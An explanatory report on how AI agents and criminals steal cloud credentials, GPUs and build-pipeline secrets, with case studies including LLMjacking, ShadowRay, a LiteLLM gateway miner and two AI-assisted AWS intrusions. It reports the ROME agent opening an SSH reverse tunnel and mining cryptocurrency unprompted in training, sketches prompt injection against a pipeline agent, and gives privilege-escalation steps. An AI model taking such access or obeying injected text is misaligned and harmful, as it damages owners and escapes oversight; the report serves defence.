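# AI agents and the theft of cloud credentials, GPUs and build pipelines

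## Why cloud credentials, GPUs and build pipelines are worth stealing

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line or web browser and chooses its own steps towards a goal. Since August 2025, criminals have used agents to break into companies' cloud accounts, and some agents have taken access or computing power in training and tests without being told to. The targets in these cases are credentials, GPUs and build pipelines. A credential is a key, token, password or other secret that proves identity to a service. GPUs are processors that train and run AI models, and they can also mine some cryptocurrencies. A build pipeline is an automated system that tests, packages and deploys software when its code changes. A thief who gets one of these often gets the others, because credentials give access to accounts that can rent GPUs, and pipelines contain many credentials.

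### How a program proves its identity

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. Customers mostly use these services through programs that send requests to start a machine, read a file or run a model. The provider must determine who sent each request and whether that sender is allowed to make it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the credentials sent with the request to decide both.

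The simplest of these is an access key, a long-lived pair made up of a key ID, which works like a user name, and a secret, which the customer can download from AWS only once, when creating the key. Sallai's *AWS IAM deep dive* explains how programs use the pair to sign their requests. The program computes a signature from the secret and the contents of the request, and sends the signature without the secret. AWS repeats the computation with its own copy of the secret and checks that the results match. A match proves only that the sender had the secret, so a thief who copies the pair can use it from a laptop in another country unless the owner has added further conditions. The second check that protects a person's account is usually missing, because a program running unattended can't confirm a login on a phone. The key also keeps working until someone revokes it.

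A key's access depends on policies, the rules a customer writes about what each identity may do. The account owner's credentials give access to everything in the account, while a tightly restricted key for a backup program might give access to a single folder. Stolen keys vary enormously in value, and a thief usually has to try one to find out what it's worth.

A role is a named set of permissions that a person, program or machine can take on temporarily. Whoever takes it on receives a temporary credential, which has an ID and a secret like an access key, plus a session token and an expiry time. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, the credential lasts from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS refuses any request made with it. AWS recommends temporary credentials over access keys partly because stolen copies soon stop working. Expiry is less of an obstacle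 to an intruder who is still inside the machine that obtained the credential, since that machine can request a new one. Google Cloud has a similar arrangement, in which a program's identity is called a service account and a service account key is the equivalent of an access key.

### Where credentials lie

A program needs its credential when it runs, so the credential has to be stored where the program can read it. It is often in an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts) or in a configuration file next to the code. Other software running under the same user can generally read both. Thieves now look for the configuration files of AI tools in particular. *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, ITmedia's account of Google's threat research from September 2026, describes malware that searches developers' computers for these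 files, which often contain paid API keys (keys to a single online service, such as a model provider's) in plain text.

Secrets slip from files into code repositories, the shared stores where developers keep their code and its history. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that it found 28.65 million new ones in public contributions to the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. The number of contributions grew by 43 per cent, so the rate of leaks per contribution fell slightly. Private repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret. Roughly 28 per cent of incidents began outside repositories, in chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste a key because a colleague needs it at once.

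Deleting a leaked key from the current code does not help much, because the repository's history still contains it. The owner has to revoke the key, and many never do. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026.

Credentials can also be found in storage buckets, which are online folders for backups, logs and exported data. A server backup usually includes the server's configuration files. If the owner has made a bucket public, deliberately or by mistake, anyone can download its contents without a credential.

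The metadata service can expose credentials even when nobody has stored a secret on the machine. It is an internal address that a rented cloud machine can query for information about itself, including temporary credentials for whatever role the customer has attached to the machine. It is meant to improve security by sparing developers from storing an access key there, and AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that the provider replaces the credentials automatically before they expire. However, every application on the machine can request them. AWS warns especially about services that fetch web addresses on behalf of others, since an outsider may be able to make such a service fetch the credentials and pass them on. A newer version of the metadata service requires the caller to obtain a session token with a separate request first, which defeats many of these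 attacks. It does not stop code that already runs on the machine, so an agent with a command line there can make both requests as easily as any legitimate program.

### What a build pipeline holds

Developers usually automate the testing and installation of each new version of their software. When the code changes, a service such as GitHub Actions starts a workflow, a list of steps that fetch the code, install the packages it depends on, run the tests, and publish the result or put it on the company's servers. A machine called a runner carries out the steps. GitHub supplies a fresh runner for each job, but some organisations use their own machines, which may sit inside the company network and keep traces of earlier jobs.

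The last steps of a build pipeline need secrets. To publish a package, the runner needs a token for the package registry, the public library from which other developers install it. It also needs a cloud credential to deploy to the cloud and a repository token to write anything back to the project. A hijacked run may expose these secrets, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Some projects avoid storing a cloud key by using OIDC federation, in which the cloud accepts the pipeline's signed identity and issues a temporary credential, but malicious code inside an authorised job may be able to request that credential too.

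The registry token can matter most, since it may let a thief publish a poisoned version of a package that many other companies then install. Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025, spread through software packages and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in data from 6,943 of those machines, 59 per cent of which were build runners rather than personal workstations.

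Strangers can run code on a project's build pipeline because of how open-source projects take contributions. Anyone can copy a public project, change the copy and propose the change to the owners, which GitHub calls a pull request. The owners want to know whether the change works before they spend time reading it, so the pipeline tests it, which means running the stranger's code. Because of this, GitHub by default gives a job triggered by an outside pull request a read-only token and no other secrets.

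Some jobs need more than that, for instance to label proposals or post test results. For these, GitHub offers a trigger named `pull_request_target`, which gives the job the project's secrets and is safe as long as the job runs only the owners' existing code. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes how projects undo this protection. A developer wants to test outside contributions with a tool that requires a secret, so they change the workflow to fetch the stranger's version of the code. Fetching it is harmless, but the next step runs the tests on a machine that holds the project's secrets, following instructions from a file the stranger wrote. Even installing dependencies can be enough, because packages may run code during installation. GitHub Security Lab has warned that this mistake can give a stranger write access to the repository as well as its secrets.

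On 18 June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard fetching step that by default refuses to retrieve a stranger's proposed code in these privileged jobs. Workflows that download the code by some other means, or that start when somebody comments on an issue, are as exposed as before. GitHub also plans to block the trigger by default from 2 December 2026 in public projects that have no rule of their own about it.

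### How computing turns into money

Cryptojacking, mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers, came first. Mining takes a lot of computation and is normally profitable only if the coins are worth more than the hardware and electricity. A thief pays for neither, so even very inefficient mining is profitable. In a campaign that AWS described, intruders with stolen credentials checked the account's permissions and quotas (the limits on how many machines a customer may run) and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They started groups of GPU-heavy machines and protected them against shutdown, according to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*, which dates the discovery to early November 2025.

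LLMjacking applies the same idea to AI models, which the thief runs on someone else's account or server. The security company Sysdig first saw it in April 2024, and its researcher Brucato (2024) named it that May in *LLMjacking*. The thieves had taken cloud credentials from a web server with a known flaw, then used a script that could test whether credentials worked on any of ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a proxy, a server that passes users' requests to the models without showing them the credentials. He inferred that the thieves meant to sell access, which is reasonable, though the evidence is circumstantial.

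The evidence that stolen access is resold is now much firmer. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's investigators have identified services that collect stolen model access and sell it to subscribers, and that some victims' bills have reached a million dollars. It and Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* both report that Google expects criminals to prefer this trade to mining. Mining earns money slowly, whereas subscribers pay immediately for access that would otherwise cost them more.

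Some intruders want the computing power for themselves. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group it links to China, installed an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) inside cloud environments the group had broken into. This would give the group free computing and, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, let it avoid the monitoring that commercial AI companies apply to customers' requests.

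An idle GPU is attractive to a thief because using it delays no one. If a thief takes over a busy one, someone's training run slows down and they complain. Where the owner rents the machine at a fixed rate, using it while it is idle may not even change the bill. Ticong adds that research organisations use so much computing that an extra AI workload is easy to overlook.

But the victim doesn't need to have any GPUs. ITmedia describes a case in which a thief entered a company's Google Cloud account using a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The thief turned on an AI service, applied for a larger GPU quota and started several large machines at the company's expense, in effect stealing the company's credit with its provider. Help Net Security reports several other incidents in which intruders turned on AI services that had been off, so a company that doesn't use AI models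 can still be billed for them.

### Directed, steered and unprompted agents

Agents enter this trade in different ways, and it matters who wanted the theft.

A directed agent is one that an attacker runs against a victim to carry out a crime the attacker has chosen. For example, a thief might buy a stolen access key, give it to an agent and ask for a copy of every customer database the key can reach. The agent then finds the databases, copies them and delivers the files.

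A steered agent belongs to the victim, but an outsider manipulates it into misusing its access. Suppose a software project has an agent in its build pipeline that sorts incoming bug reports. A stranger files a report with instructions for the agent to post the project's publishing token in its reply, and the agent does so. Planting such instructions where an agent will read them is called prompt injection.

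An agent can take access or computing power beyond its task unprompted, with no attacker involved. Suppose a company asks its agent to speed up a slow test suite. The agent finds another team's cloud key in a configuration file and uses it to rent a GPU machine, which makes the tests run faster. The agent did this without being asked, and no one outside the company gained from it.

A directed agent usually starts without legitimate access and has to gain access somehow. Steered and unprompted agents often start with a working credential from their owner, so checking who is logging in will not reveal anything wrong.

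### One leaked key from discovery to use

Suppose a developer at a small company uploads a configuration file containing an access key to a public repository. She notices within ten minutes and deletes the file, but she does not revoke the key.

Thieves can find a leaked AWS key within minutes, because the keys have a recognisable format and a simple program can watch public repositories for them around the clock. When the security company Entro Labs deliberately leaked working AWS keys in public places, strangers began probing them after 17 minutes on average and after 9 at the fastest (GBHackers, 2025). An AI agent adds little here, because ordinary scripts already do this easily. It would be more useful for searching material that follows no pattern, such as a long chat history in which someone mentions a password and, forty messages later, the server it belongs to.

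Next the thief checks whether the key still works, whose it is, and which services respond to it. Scripts do most of this too, and Brucato described one that did so in 2024. An agent could also read the names of machines and folders to judge what kind of company it has broken into and what might be worth taking.

The map company's key belongs to a program that installs new versions of the company's website. The program cannot read customer data, but it can start machines and attach roles to them, and one role left over from an old project has administrator rights. The thief starts a machine with that role, and the machine's metadata service returns administrator credentials. Turning limited access into wider access like this is called privilege escalation, and a rule restricting which roles the program could attach would have stopped it. At this step, an agent could replace the most skilled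 human work. Every account has different permissions and leftover roles, so a fixed script soon gets stuck, and a person needs time and experience to find a combination that gives wider access. A language model can read the permissions, try a route, read the error message and try another.

With administrator rights, the thief switches on the provider's AI models, sells the access to a reseller and applies for GPUs. The thief also creates a new user with an inconspicuous name. In one real case, Google found a backdoor account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Meanwhile, the thief searches the company's buckets and databases, finds credentials for other services and repeats the process with each of them. An agent could do much of this searching and handle the errors that come up when machines fail to start. People will probably still find the buyers and collect their money.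 On Thursday the company sees its bill and revokes the leaked key, but the new user's key still works.

It is harder to establish how much of such a sequence agents carry out than how fast it went. A prepared script can also start miners in ten minutes, so speed alone is weak evidence of an agent. Adapting to failure without human help is a better clue, and Google's investigators have reported agents doing this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which a group of agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours and did its own troubleshooting. A human attacker had first broken into the cloud account the agents worked from and put the group together. Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

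## The ROME training agent and other cases of hijacked GPUs

When a company finds a cryptocurrency miner on its GPUs, an outsider has usually put it there. The best-known reported exception is ROME, a programming agent that, according to its developers, mined cryptocurrency on their GPUs during training without being asked to. Weixun Wang and colleagues (2025), whose team has links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describe the incident in two paragraphs of *Let It Flow*, a long technical report about training methods published on 31 December 2025. The story reached the news in March 2026, with articles such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and some retellings wrongly date the report to that month.

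### How ROME got a command line

ROME is a language model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 3 billion of them are active at any one time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Its developers built it for multi-step tasks, using Qwen3, one of Alibaba's families of open-weight models, as the base.

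The team trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment containing some code, the tools to work on it and a command line. ROME received a reward only if its work passed every automated test. The team chose about 2,000 tasks for this stage. Its sandbox software, ROCK, can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for people to watch every command.

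An agent in such a sandbox must be able to run code that nobody has reviewed, and it may need the internet, for instance to download packages. ROCK has a proxy that controls outgoing traffic and can apply separate network rules to each sandbox, so the team had a control that could have stopped ROME from connecting to strangers' machines. The report does not explain which rules were in force or how the traffic got past them.

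### The firewall alerts

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either a mistake in the outgoing network rules or an intruder. This was a reasonable first guess because intruders often install miners on AI servers, and mining traffic looks the same to a firewall whoever started the miner.

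But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. The task prompts contained no instructions to do this, and the tasks did not require it.

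Wang and colleagues single out two of the actions. In one, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address using SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote machine. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine opens the connection, and the outside machine can then send commands back through it. This can get around firewalls, which usually block logins from outside but restrict outgoing connections less. In the other action, the agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues say this took computing away from training and raised costs, so the GPUs were apparently not idle.

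The report mentions no stolen credentials. The agent seems to have used access its machine already had, so stricter login checks would have made no difference. Allowing outgoing connections only to approved addresses would have stopped the tunnel and cut the miner off from the servers that coordinate mining. Denying the sandboxes access to GPUs would also have stopped the mining.

### What the report leaves open

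The match between alerts and logs is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic. But the published account doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check what the commands were.

The agent may, for instance, have run someone else's malicious code. The team built many of its tasks from material in more than 20,000 public repositories, and a poisoned package can start a miner and open an outside connection as soon as someone installs it. This would also appear in the logs as a tool call followed by suspicious traffic. The team writes that the agent acted "proactively", which counts against this explanation, but it does not say how it ruled out poisoned code. Readers have argued about this in the comments on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. One commenter could not imagine competent researchers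 missing a planted instruction or an employee's miner, but another found it easy to imagine.

ROME may not have been the model responsible. The report says the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME. But the passage is in a chapter about preparing training data, and the team produced much of that data by having other models, including Anthropic's Claude and a larger Qwen model, work through tasks in sandboxes. The alerts could date from that earlier stage, as one LessWrong commenter noticed.

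The team gives no figure for the GPUs, hours or money involved, and does not say whether the mining earned anything, who owned the outside address, or what task the agent was working on at the time. It says it analysed the incidents statistically, but it describes only the categories it found, not how many incidents fell into each. No one outside the team appears to have confirmed the case. An entry in an international incident database, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is not independent confirmation.

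### Did the agent want money?

Many retellings attribute a motive to the agent. Oramas's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (2026) says that the agent had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The blockchain company BlockEden.xyz (2026) compares the agent to an intern who embezzles company funds to hire extra help. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the case to convergent instrumental goals, the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to seek the same things, such as money and computing power, because these help with almost any aim.

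The only support for this in *Let It Flow* is a phrase calling the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests the actions were a means to an end, but "side effects" suggests they served none. According to a LessWrong commenter, an AI-text detector also flagged the passage as machine-written. Other commenters disputed how reliable such detectors are, and the events could be real even if an AI drafted the text, but the flag is another reason not to rely heavily on the word "instrumental".

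Money could have been a means to the agent's goals only if the agent had a use for it. ROME's reward depended on passing tests in a sandbox, and money would not have helped it pass. The agent would also have needed a wallet it could spend from and someone to pay. *sfv's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, favours this kind of reading and gives a hypothetical example in which an agent told to cut a town's electricity costs mines cryptocurrency to pay someone to switch off lights. The reading would make sense for that task, but nothing in the report suggests that ROME had one like it. Mining would not have given the agent more computing power either, because it used up GPUs the agent could already reach. The tunnel fits the theory a little better, since an agent hindered by network rules might look for a way around them.

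A simpler reading appears in Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say*, where the actions emerged as the agent explored different ways of interacting with its environment. Reinforcement learning relies on trying varied actions, and over a very large number of attempts a few of them will be bizarre. It can also reward whatever else happened during a successful attempt. ROME's training method divided each attempt into chunks, most of which ended in a tool call, and weighted each chunk by

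γ^Δ × R

where R is the final reward, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ were 0.95, a chunk 20 steps before the end of a successful attempt would receive about 36 per cent of the full reward, whether it had fixed the bug or started a miner. A pointless detour could therefore become slightly more likely next time, unless it also turned up in enough failed attempts to cancel the effect.

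Exploration does not explain why the agent mined cryptocurrency in particular. Setting up a miner takes several correct steps in the right order, which random typing would not produce. The model must have learned the steps, probably from texts about servers and malware in its training data, and something in the task may have prompted it to use them.

One LessWrong commenter quoted a follow-up message from the social network X that they attributed to Alibaba. It gives a plausible trigger, saying that a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server departed from its instructions and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. If so, the agent was acting out a scenario, not trying to make money. But the message also says that monitoring caught the incident immediately and that it stayed inside a strictly isolated sandbox, whereas the technical report describes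 repeated violations, a connection to an outside address and real costs. The two accounts can't both be complete, and they may describe different incidents.

The timing of the alerts is weak evidence against a learned strategy. If rewards had taught the agent to mine, the alerts should have become more frequent during training, but the team saw no clear pattern. A better test would be to give the same tasks to copies of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning and count the violations. Varying whether money could help with the task would test the theory that the agent mined for that reason. The report describes neither experiment. The simpler reading fits the facts better, but the team hasn't shown that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour either.

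### The team's remedies

After the alerts, the team collected logs from across its dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories. The first was harmful actions, including those an outsider induces. The second was breaches of limits people had set. The third was conduct that makes an agent hard to trust or audit, such as hiding a side objective or tampering with logs.

The team then built training tasks that contained traps. A task to edit code, for example, might nudge an agent towards changing a protected system file as a shortcut. The team hid the traps in instructions, code repositories and tool descriptions. For each task, it produced a model solution that avoided the trap, for use in later training. Axios reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model.

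The report describes these remedies without giving the number of violations before and after, so it is hard to say how well they worked. Many of the traps test whether an outsider can steer the agent, which is a different problem from an agent that starts mining unprompted. Even a well-trained agent would need firm network rules at this scale, because one violation in every 10,000 attempts would still mean about 100 violations in a million.

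### Exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its job interface requires no login unless the owner adds one, so anyone who can reach it over the network can run programs on the cluster. Security researchers regard this as a serious flaw, but as of November 2025 the maintainers had never directly fixed it, because they consider it safe on the closed networks Ray is intended for. Many owners leave the interface open to the internet anyway.

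*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes what happened to some of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for the security company Oligo, which had reported an earlier wave of attacks on Ray in March 2024. A few thousand Ray servers were reachable from the internet then. By November 2025 there were more than 200,000, although some were honeypots (decoys that record what attackers do) and Oligo had confirmed only some of the rest as vulnerable or already compromised.

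The intruders needed no credential. They submitted a job through the open interface, then used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every machine in the cluster. The program measured the available processors and GPUs and claimed about 60 per cent of them for mining. Hijacked clusters also searched for other exposed clusters, so the campaign spread by itself. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the group's account on 5 November, and the group moved to GitHub within days. GitHub blocked the group on 17 November, but it returned within two hours.

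One cluster that the group took over had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The intruders also looked for A100s, Nvidia GPUs that rent for $3 to $4 an hour. On one such system, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as 0 per cent busy while a program was occupying 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a miner was running undetected by Ray's monitoring. A reading of zero is therefore poor evidence that a GPU is idle, and it does not show whether the owner had been using these GPUs before.

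Elsewhere the intruders clearly took over machines that were in use. Lumelsky and Elbaz found companies' production applications running on hijacked clusters, and the attackers often shut down legitimate work along with rival miners. Apart from the group's own miner, one script targeted almost any program that used more than a quarter of a processor, which could easily include a customer's training run. This seems inconsistent with the group's restraint in claiming only 60 per cent of the resources, since an owner is quite likely to notice when a job stops.

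Oligo presents the campaign as AI attacking AI, but its evidence that AI carried out the attack is limited. The group's scripts contained the kind of explanatory notes and unnecessary messages that language models often add to code, and one comment reads like a reply to a follow-up request. A model probably wrote some of the scripts, but this doesn't show that an agent chose the targets or ran the operation. The campaign needed only an ordinary script to spread. The intruders also read the error messages in Ray's logs and sent corrected programs, but a person with a chatbot could also have done that, and the report doesn't establish who made the corrections.

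Besides mining on the GPUs, the intruders found a database password with full administrator rights. The hijacked machines also held cloud credentials and other security tokens, and one server had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. A firewall around the cluster and a login on its control interface would have protected all of this as well as the GPUs.

Attackers also target programs for running models on a single server. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, describes cryptocurrency-mining malware on servers running Ollama, a tool for hosting open-weight models. The miner uses at most half of the CPU, so an infected server may not look overloaded.

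### A model gateway on AWS

On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed cryptocurrency mining on an AWS machine named LiteLLM-Proxy, and it published the case on 9 July. The machine was a model gateway, a server that passes requests on to AI models and holds the access they require. It ran LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway program. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the machine had a role with access to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that it had downloaded a common mining program and was repeatedly contacting known mining servers.

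This attack took place on an AI gateway, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI agent carried it out. The intruder probably did not use a GPU either, since the models behind a gateway run elsewhere and the gateway itself doesn't need one. Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* says the activity was consistent with mining Monero, a cryptocurrency whose mining method suits ordinary processors. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* says the gateway seemed to be supporting LiteLLM activity, so it was probably in service at the time.

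The processor was probably the least valuable thing on that machine. An intruder could probably have obtained the role's temporary credentials and used its access to Bedrock for LLMjacking. The abuse Darktrace described was ordinary mining, possibly because the intruder's tools automatically installed a miner on any machine they reached and nobody looked at what else was there.

In August, Microsoft (2026) described attackers who installed a miner on a LiteLLM gateway and also collected secrets from the running software and copied data from its database. Such gateways can hold keys to several model providers as well as the keys they issue to their own users. An owner who finds a miner on one should replace all of those keys, even if there is no sign that anyone copied them.

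## Two cloud intrusions run with AI help

On 28 November 2025 an intruder started with one leaked key and gained full control of a company's AWS account in about ten minutes, probably with some help from a language model. Sysdig, the security company that first described LLMjacking, published an analysis of the intrusion in February 2026. In May it recorded a second intrusion, in which it believes an AI agent carried out every step after entry.

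### From a public bucket to an administrator's key

The AWS victim kept documents for its AI models in storage buckets that anyone on the internet could read. The buckets also held a working access key meant for testing, so the intruder needed only public read access to get a valid credential. The buckets had names typical of AI tools, and the intruder was searching for such names, according to Brucato and Clark (2026) in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

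The key belonged to a user that the company had probably created to connect its AI models with Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs, called functions, on demand. The user was in a group with read-only access across the account. The intruder couldn't change anything with that access, but could list databases, machines, roles and functions and see which might be worth changing.

The intruder first tried to take on roles called `admin` and `Administrator` but failed. Brucato and Clark give conflicting accounts of two other roles, `sysadmin` and `netadmin`. Their text lists these among the failures, but their timeline shows the intruder taking them on six minutes after stealing the key. If the timeline is right, these two roles probably did not give full control, because the intruder kept looking for it.

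The stolen key also let the intruder replace the code of existing functions. A function runs with the permissions of its own role, regardless of who wrote its code, and the role of one function, `EC2-init`, had administrator rights. The intruder could not use the stolen key to create an administrator's key directly, but could use it to rewrite `EC2-init` to create one.

The intruder replaced the function's code three times. At first they targeted a user called `adminGH`, who was not an administrator despite the name. The final version created a new access key for `frick`, who was an administrator, and returned the key in the function's output. The intruder also had permission to change the function's settings, and raised its time limit from 3 seconds to 30 so that the code could finish.

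According to Brucato and Clark, this happened eight minutes after the theft of the first key. Three minutes later, the intruder used the new key to create another administrator, named `backdoor-admin`. The company could have stopped this sequence by giving `EC2-init` a narrower role, or by letting the test user change only the functions it worked on.

### What the intruder did as administrator

Brucato and Clark count 19 compromised identities by adding the five users the intruder controlled to the 14 sessions in which the intruder took on six roles. Counting each role once gives 11. An administrator can create keys for other users, and the intruder did so for four existing ones. The company would have had to find all of these keys to be sure of shutting the intruder out.

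The account was one of several in the company's AWS organisation. The intruder tried to enter others through a role that AWS creates by default in member accounts, but none of the recorded attempts succeeded. Inside the first account, the intruder collected stored secrets, logs, source code and files from internal buckets.

They also tried the AI models on Bedrock. After checking that the company did not log its model requests, they accepted the terms for some of Anthropic's Claude models on the company's behalf. They then made 13 calls to nine models in just under an hour. So few calls look more like a test of what worked than real use, and such a test would be useful to a thief planning to resell the access.

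Near the end of the intrusion, the intruder tried five times to start one of AWS's large GPU machines and failed only because AWS had none free. The intruder did start a less powerful machine with eight GPUs, at $32.77 an hour. Brucato and Clark estimate that running it would have cost about $23,600 a month, but the intruder shut it down after five minutes, for unknown reasons, so it cost the victim roughly $3.

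A script the intruder had stored in the victim's buckets would have prepared such a machine for training a model and opened a public page for running code on it. The page would have kept working after the company revoked the stolen keys. Brucato and Clark don't know whether the intruder wanted to train a model or resell the computing power. The company ended the intruder's access after an hour and 51 minutes.

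Administrator rights made both the model calls and the GPU launch possible. But an AWS organisation can set rules that bind even the administrators of its member accounts. A rule allowing only the models and machine types the company used would have blocked all others.

### Did a language model take part?

Brucato and Clark believe that the intruder used language models throughout, to explore the account, write code and make decisions. Part of their evidence is the account numbers the intruder used when trying to enter other AWS accounts. Two of these were 123456789012 and its reverse, 210987654321, and language models often make up plausible values when they lack real ones. But AWS uses the first number as an example in its documentation, so a person who copied a sample script without editing it could have tried it too. A third number may belong to a real company outside the organisation,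 and a list left over from an earlier break-in would explain that just as well as a language model making the number up.

The setup script also tried to download training code from a nonexistent GitHub repository under Anthropic's name. This is the best clue, because people who write a script for their own use normally know where their code is. But the script had a comment about fetching the repository "if exists" and continued if the download failed, so its author was apparently guessing, which people also do.

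The style of the code is weaker evidence. The code for the hijacked function handled errors thoroughly and had comments in Serbian. Models often write like this and comment in the user's language, but a careful Serbian programmer could have written the same code. The intruder replaced the function about two minutes after trying the roles, too fast to have written the code by hand. However, a person with a prepared script would only have had to change the target's name, and Brucato and Clark call this way of gaining administrator rights known and documented. The intruder named one session `claude-session`, which could refer to the tool they were using or to the models they wanted to use.

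As with the ShadowRay scripts, all of this evidence concerns who wrote the code, and a person with a chatbot could have run it. The published timeline is fairly consistent with a person running the attack, since it lists no events between the 11th minute and the 58th, and Sysdig says that a human directing a model leaves noticeable breaks. The timeline may omit minor actions, so the real break could have been shorter.

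Some press coverage overstated AI's role. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, for example, treats the clues as confirmation that AI directed the attack, but they suggest only that a model wrote some of the code.

AWS replied that its services "operated as designed" and that the compromise came through misconfigured buckets, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. This is true, since AWS accepted a valid key and enforced the permissions its customer had written. The intruder got in through the buckets, but could use a leaked test key to take control of the account because the function had an administrator role. AWS's advice in the same statement to grant least privilege applies to that role too.

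Two security executives who spoke to Hackread also blamed ordinary failings. Jason Soroko of Sectigo cited the exposed key, and Shane Barney of Keeper Security cited loose privileges. Barney thought AI had sped up the attack rather than created a new kind, which seems right for this case.

### From a Marimo notebook to a database

Marimo is a program for writing and running Python code in browser-based documents called notebooks. The Hacker News (2026) explains that versions up to 0.20.4 had a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server open a command line on it without logging in. Sysdig (2026) saw several different attacks that used the flaw within three days of its disclosure on 8 April 2026. Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw, but an intruder found a vulnerable server on 10 May.

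*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder then searched the server's configuration files and environment variables and found two cloud credentials. One was an AWS access key with permission to list and read entries in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. One entry contained the private SSH key for a bastion, a gateway machine that staff use to log in to an internal network. A file on the bastion contained the password for an internal database, and the intruder copied the whole database.

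Updating Marimo would have kept the intruder out. The notebook server probably had no need for the bastion's SSH key, so blocking the server's access key from reading that secret would have protected the internal network. The bastion also accepted logins from six addresses belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose network the intruder was using to keep changing address. Allowing logins only from the victim's own addresses would have blocked those logins.

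Clark's timestamps give the following sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first connection |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook server | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins | 30 s |
| 19:26:31 | First request to AWS | 62 min 47 s |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the SSH key | 63 min 8 s |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the bastion | 66 min 46 s |
| 19:32:23 | Last copying from the database | 68 min 39 s |

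Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but his timestamps span nearly 69 minutes. The Hacker News more accurately gives a little over an hour. Clark also says four minutes passed between the search for credentials and the first AWS request. In fact, the request came 62 minutes after the search began and, according to his own timeline, 48 minutes after the intruder left the notebook server. The four-minute figure probably refers to the later gap between requesting the SSH key and using it, which was 3 minutes 38 seconds.

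The mistake matters because a person might have stepped in during a long pause, looked at the stolen credentials and decided what to do with them. Clark attributes the pause to moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, but he doesn't establish whether a person or a program moved them.

### Signs of an agent on the bastion

Clark accepts that a good script could have produced the speed, the parallel logins and the changing addresses. But he argues that a language model wrote the commands as it went along. Most of his evidence comes from the last 113 seconds, on the bastion.

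One block of commands there began with a comment in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". A finished script has little reason to contain such a remark. A person might write one, but Clark rules that out because the commands came from six addresses at intervals of less than a second. Yet he also writes that a block arrived every 10 seconds, and the bastion timestamps he prints with the commands are between 8 and 22 seconds apart. A person could paste prepared commands at that rate while software changed the addresses, but would find it much harder to read each result, ask a chatbot what to do next and paste in its answer. The pace therefore counts against a person using a chatbot.

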